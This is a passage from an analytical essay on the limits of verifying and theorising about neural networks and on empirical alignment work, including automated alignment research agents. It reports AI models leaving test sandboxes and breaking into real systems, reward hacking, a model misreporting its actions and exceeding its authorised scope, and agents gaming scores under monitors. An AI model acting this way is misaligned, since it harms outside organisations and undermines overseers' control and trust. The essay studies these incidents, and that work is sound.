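| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Can changing one or more pixels change the label? |

Research teams, including some that built verifiers, proposed these problems, and the tools didn't necessarily solve all of them. The transformers have only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Language models have more than a million times as many parameters as these transformers. The sentence classifier takes in 30 numbers derived from another model's output, and a proof about the classifier doesn't cover that model.

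NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't rule out verifying particular networks. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, and the competition included some of these. But even a more powerful verifier would need a precisely defined property to check, and nobody has defined "never deceives the user" as a region of outputs.

### Loops, tools and memory

Undecidability can return when the same network runs repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that a ReLU network run this way, with layers only four units wide, can imitate any computer program.

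The main trick is to store a string of bits as one base-4 number, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The string "10" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Multiplying by 4 gives 3.25, so the first digit is 3, and subtracting 3 leaves 0.25, which stands for the remaining "0". Two of the four numbers hold the program's memory and current state, a third is for scratch work, and the fourth records whether the starting numbers contained an invalid digit.

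How hard it is to predict whether the network will ever reach a forbidden region then depends on the time limit:

- With a limit small enough to run through, the problem is NP-complete.
- With a limit that may be exponentially large, such as a 100-digit number of steps, it takes exponential time in the worst case.
- With no limit, it is undecidable.

The proof needs exact arithmetic. Each shift multiplies the stored number by 4, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to more than 1 after 27 shifts. An ordinary computer would lose the stored program long before undecidability mattered. Bournez and colleagues also built their network by hand, and their result doesn't show how often training produces anything like it. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail in many handcrafted cases and accept this in exchange for a simple theory.

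An AI agent can avoid the precision problem by keeping its memory in files. A language model normally stops when it produces an end-of-text token or reaches a fixed length, but Melo and colleagues point out that an agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may have no limit. If the agent can also write and run programs, predicting what it will eventually do includes predicting what those programs will do.

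Real disks are finite, so a much larger computer could in theory check every state, but a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 states. Melo and colleagues instead propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes the question decidable again, but answering it can still take a great deal of computation. If a tool can return 1,000 different answers at each of 20 steps, there are 10^60 possible histories to check.

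Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers systems that rewrite themselves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine for every such system whether its next version will still be safe. He argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that a supervisor able to check a general system would itself need checking.

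Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment. A developer could therefore require a proof that each new version is safe before allowing the change. Finding such a proof may take great intelligence, but a simple program can check it. He counts this as giving up some generality, because the system must also reject safe changes that it can't prove safe. The theorem doesn't quantify how much less useful this would make the system.

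### Systems that have to run

Rice's theorem concerns all programs at once, whereas Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility applies to a single system whose rules and starting state are completely known. His standard example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite of its left neighbour's colour otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, the centre cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, with no obvious pattern.

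Wolfram claims that there is no shortcut to finding the centre's colour at step one million. A predictor is itself a computation, so if the system already computes as powerfully as any predictor could, the predictor can't generally reach the result sooner. Training the taxi network is reducible, meaning that it does have a shortcut. Each step shrinks the error to 60% of its previous value, so 0.6^t gives the share remaining after t steps without computing the steps in between.

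Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that sufficiently general AI must show undecidable and irreducible behaviour, so perfect alignment is impossible. They suggest relying on varied agents that keep one another in check. They recorded 1,029 comments from ten debates among language models and found that open models changed their opinions more than proprietary ones. The experiments studied persuasion and didn't test whether anyone could have predicted the changes.

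Their conclusion also requires more than irreducibility. A system can be unpredictable in detail and still obey a limit that we can prove. For example, every cell in Rule 30 will be black or white, even if nobody can predict which. A developer can also find out how an irreducible model will answer a known prompt by first running a copy in a sandbox, provided that the copy receives the same inputs and random choices.

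The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't predict every action of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goal. This is plausible, but knowing the goal can still let them predict the outcome, as when a weak chess player predicts that a strong program will win. The harder problem for alignment is that nobody knows a trained model's goal in the way we know a chess program's.

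### What the network meets

A complete theory of a network would describe only how it turns inputs into outputs. An agent's behavior also depends on its users, the websites it reads and other agents, some of which may be trying to mislead it. Its own actions change what it encounters next. Someone who knew every fare the taxi network could charge would still need to know about the city's traffic to predict how many passengers it would overcharge.

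Simon and colleagues answer a version of this objection, which says that we need a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning. They think we need both. The two theories together may be enough to predict performance on text similar to the training data, but they don't describe everyone who might use the model.

The objection is weaker for control. A bridge engineer designs for a maximum weight and doesn't need to forecast every lorry. A verifier likewise covers every input in a region without knowing which ones will occur. The difficulty is choosing a region wide enough to include real use but small enough to check.

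### Averages and a single act

Learning mechanics, like the physics of gases, aims to predict averages without following every part. This is a good answer to the argument from irreducibility when people want to know the average loss. Individual cells in Rule 30 may be unpredictable even if the share of black cells approaches a fixed value.

Predicting average behavior helps less when one rare act would be a disaster. For example, if a box holds 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or right half, then on average 50 are on the left. If the molecules move independently, the chance that all 100 are on the left is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If they are stuck together in one lump, the average is still 50, but that chance is one half. A theory that predicted only the average could not distinguish these two cases.

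Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a prompt that makes one copy misbehave may well work on the others.

Physicists can also predict rare events when they know how the parts of a system depend on one another. A comparable theory of networks might let developers calculate that a model makes a dangerous choice once in a billion uses. The chance of at least one such choice in a billion independent uses would then be 63%. Nobody would know when it would happen, but the developer would know enough not to release the model. So the analogy with physics helps only if the theory covers rare events as well as averages. Researchers can barely make such estimates yet, even for small trained networks.

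### Catastrophes on paper

In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) makes a stronger claim. Yao argues from geometry that any network flexible enough to be useful must contain "catastrophic" points almost everywhere, and that no training method can therefore make it safe.

Yao counts the boundaries where a unit in a ReLU network switches on or off as catastrophes, but the network's output doesn't jump there. If a taxi charges 2 euros for the first kilometre and 1 euro for each kilometre after that, the fare has such a boundary at one kilometre, and driving ten metres past it adds one cent. Yao calculates that over 40% of inputs are "catastrophically unstable" in a network with 100 units and two input variables, but this figure measures how close inputs are to such boundaries, not how much harm crossing one would do.

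The formulas also conflict. In one, smaller disturbances to the input correctly reach fewer boundaries, but in another they produce more catastrophes. Yao uses the second formula to calculate that the largest safe network has about 0.00003 parameters. By that standard, even the two-weight taxi network is unsafe, although it has no ReLU units and no boundaries.

For other networks, Yao argues that almost every smooth function is full of singularities, and that a network able to approximate any function must therefore have them. The theorem Yao cites, by Hassler Whitney, doesn't establish this. It shows that the singularities of a typical smooth map from one plane to another can only be folds along curves and isolated cusps, which don't fill the plane. And an architecture that can represent a dangerous function won't necessarily learn it, because training doesn't choose functions at random.

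Yao's best evidence is adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail badly. They are a serious weakness of real networks, but they don't occur around every input. For some images, a basic verifier could easily prove that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel value would alter the label, and the designers of the vision-transformer problems left those images out of the 2025 competition.

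## Control without a theory, and whether theory would arrive in time

Developers have gone ahead without proofs or a theory. They train a model, test it, fix the failures they find, and test it again. This loop is slow because someone has to think of each fix, try it, and check that it works in other situations without damaging the model's other abilities. In 2026 researchers working with Anthropic began to hand the loop to AI agents. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with little human help. A broader experiment in August is the best case so far for control without a theory.

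### Agents that search for fixes

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures. These included deception, sycophancy, obeying harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, and making claims that a given source doesn't support. For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, that clearly showed it. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

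1. Read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then choose a training method.
2. Write a short paper that describes the method and why it should work.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another AI model that rejects shortcuts such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and share the result with the other agents.

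Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and scored each benchmark by the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed. Training that raises a model's rate of truthful answers from 60% to 90%, for example, closes 75% of the gap. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 75%, 75% and 5% of three gaps scores 30%, although the ordinary average is 52%. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered results on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

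The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The top method also beat the original model for every failure on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

### One attempt against 150

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research, to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The participants submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for 6.4 hours on average.

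The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and includes some luck because the scores are noisy. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The agents' figure is the best result of each search, averaged over several searches, while the humans' figure is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which is a much smaller difference. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at frontier laboratories might have done better.

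The cost difference is easier to interpret. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. A single human idea could cost $1,200, at $150 an hour. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't help, since 30 runs with one did about as well as 30 without.

### How far the fixes carried

Chen and colleagues also tried the selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They ran further tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst moment of each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The methods improved on the original models in almost every comparison, but sometimes by less than the benchmarks suggested. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28%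 of the way to 1. The fix for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, lowered the audit score much further, from 8.7 to 2.1.

The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When one team of agents received scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but just 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Chen and colleagues write that such outcomes are hard to predict without running the experiment, so they recommend using as many benchmarks as possible. But more benchmarks help only with cases that somebody has thought of.

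Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, although Anthropic writes that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. These methods passed the capability check because it used only 200 prompts and could not detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The agents produced the chosen change in behaviour, but the experiment doesn't establish that the side effects were small.

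In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in audits that covered all ten failures together. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet was optimising the score from those audits, so the comparison covers only the failures they measure.

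### Whether the fixes rested on an explanation

Every method came with an explanation, because the agents had to argue from first principles why a failure arises and why their method should fix it. The winning agent for deception argued that the target model can give the right answer but gives a different one under pressure. For example, the model answers Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, but it may name another city if the user offers a tip for saying what they want to hear. The agent's method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. The method also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, because the model might otherwise have learned to contradict everything.

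The best human proposal had the same core idea. It cited an earlier experiment on the same model, in which researchers raised the model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86% by copying activations from a neutral prompt into a pressured one. That experiment supports the diagnosis more directly than the training's success does.

So this fix rested on an informal account of one failure, much as inoculation prompting does. But Chen and colleagues scored the methods and not the explanations, and a method can work for a different reason from the one its inventor gives. To find out which ingredients mattered for sycophancy, they restricted what the agents could use and ran the search again:

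| What the agents could use | Most of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers, public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to each token. The winning unrestricted method first steered the copy's activations away from sycophancy, so that the model had better answers to match. Steering came from interpretability research, and its use here is the kind of result the pragmatic camp hopes for. But the agents found the combination by trying many methods, and had no theory to predict that it would win. Each figure comes from a single search, so the small differences mean little.

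The agents need a benchmark before they can start. An earlier version of the work on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title restricts the claim to well-characterised failures. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could break down. They suggest training a forecaster to predict new failures from a model's training setup, and developing better estimates of very small risks. Theorists are trying to make both kinds of prediction.

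### What testing missed in 2026

During cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, several OpenAI models left their test environment and accessed other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

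Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the OpenAI incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and a lot of evidence supports him. The models were running with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of the company's own incidents to a misconfigured environment at an outside tester. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed unwanted behaviour in late May and that a monitor raised another alert on 27 June, but that staff let the evaluation continue. Acting on those warnings did not require a theory of deep networks.

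However, a misconfiguration explains only why a model could reach outside systems, not why it then did things that nobody had authorised. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes among its lessons for alignment that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it, is common, and that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

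Part of this was predictable without any theory, because a model rewarded for a behaviour will probably show more of it. It is much harder to predict how far training a model to persist will carry over to situations where it ought to stop. Researchers had the same difficulty with the models trained on insecure code.

The companies' remedies cover both the models and the controls around them. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. Anthropic planned changes to containment, its rules for outside testers and the models themselves, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Monitoring helped in the next incident, on 20 September, when another OpenAI agent got around a restriction during training. A monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped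 the run about two and a half hours later, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports.

### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in the company's own testing. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI found the problem through testing, before the release and without a theory of deep networks.

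But the tests came after OpenAI had paid for the training, and they showed what had changed but not why. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance, since the new model was less likely to stop before finishing a task but also less likely to stay within its limits.

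This would not have been easy to forecast from earlier tests. In OpenAI's evaluations, the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 to do better still. But the UK AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Without an explanation for why the two sets of tests ranked the models in opposite orders, a developer can't tell which trend will continue.

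### Whether theory is too slow

Critics of theory argue that AI now changes faster than any science can mature. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already contribute to their successors, and asks how alignment research can keep up. Singular learning theory is more than two decades old, and Simon and colleagues hope to solve their ten open problems within the next decade, whereas an automated search can find a usable fix in two days.

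That speed depends on quick experiments, though. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. If each attempt took three days, five agents would need 90 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They want to predict whether a fix will work before testing it, so slower experiments would make even a partial theory more useful.

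Developers can also gain some time by slowing down. Rai reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined calls in September for slower development. But a two-week pause like OpenAI's gives developers time to repair a test environment, not nearly enough to develop a theory.

Murfet gave a different reply on AXRP in 2024. He said it would be extremely embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years. He thinks that because nobody knows whether we are in that situation, people should try unless there is a very strong argument that trying is dangerous. This is a good reason to fund some theory, but it doesn't help decide how much. The timing argument is still strong against programmes that would be useful only once complete, but weaker against those that produce usable results along the way, as the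 work on learning rates did.

### Leaving the theory to AI

If AI systems will soon be better at mathematics than people are, human theorists might do better to wait. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, after helping to solve long-standing open problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. Murfet already took this prospect seriously in 2024, when he said that he had found it hard to continue with pure mathematics once he expected machines to do it in seconds for a few cents, and that this helped to move him towards alignment.

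FrontierMath is a favourable case because a computer can check the answers. New theorems are harder to check. A program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but experts have to read other proofs, and AI systems may produce them faster than experts can check them. An announcement by the model's developer doesn't replace this checking.

A proof can pass a proof checker even if its definitions don't capture the danger people care about. Yao's argument about "catastrophes" in networks, for example, would have been irrelevant to safety even if every step had been valid, because of how Yao defined "catastrophe".

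*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this kind of problem could undermine a plan to have AI systems help align their successors. The paper sets aside the possibility that the systems sabotage the research or that nobody finds a solution. Even without these failures, the research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, because much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned.

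The automated researchers' work was easier to supervise because it had precise rules and scores. Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

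AI systems are therefore likely to help most with theories that make predictions people can test. An engineer who can't follow a derivation of the best learning rate can still train a network at that rate and see whether it works. AI systems could also work on the Alignment Research Center's contest, since a computer can score the estimates. It would be much harder to check an AI-written argument that a model will never deceive anyone in untested situations, though that is the argument people would most want a theory to support.

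### Whether theory helps capability as much as safety

The last objection is that a better theory would also help developers build more powerful systems, and so might do as much harm as good. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put this to Murfet as a concern that follows from how many people in AI safety judge research, which is by how much it advances alignment relative to capability. They agreed that the answer depends on what is holding each side back:

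| | Capability needs new theory | Capability doesn't need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs new theory** | depends on which gains more | strong case for theory |
| **Alignment doesn't need new theory** | strong case against theory | depends on which gains more |

Murfet placed the world in the upper right. He said that progress in capability had needed essentially no theory, whereas alignment did not seem to have benefited greatly from empirical work. He also gave a reason, taken from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, to expect the two problems to differ. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain many things in the training data, so a network may learn them deeply. The behaviour that developers add by fine-tuning may be shallower and more likely to break when conditions change. Ordinary training would then be enough for capability, while alignment would need a way to tell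 deep structures from shallow ones. Murfet presented this as a motivating story without much support yet.

The evidence since then supports the first half of his position better than the second. Models have kept improving without a new theory of learning. But the automated researchers reduced all ten of their target failures, so empirical work can clearly help with failures that people know how to measure. The clearest practical success of theory, muP, also improves capability, because it lets developers train better models with the same amount of computing. Patterning could be used for either control or capability, since the equation works for any behaviour that a developer can measure.

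Murfet admitted that he had no systematic way to weigh these effects, and said that he and his colleagues favour directions where the benefit to alignment seems large enough. The balance is sometimes clear. For example, an estimate of how often a finished model will make a rare and dangerous choice helps someone decide whether to release it, and does little to make the model more powerful. Murfet also said he would reconsider if progress in capability stalled and theory looked likely to restart it.
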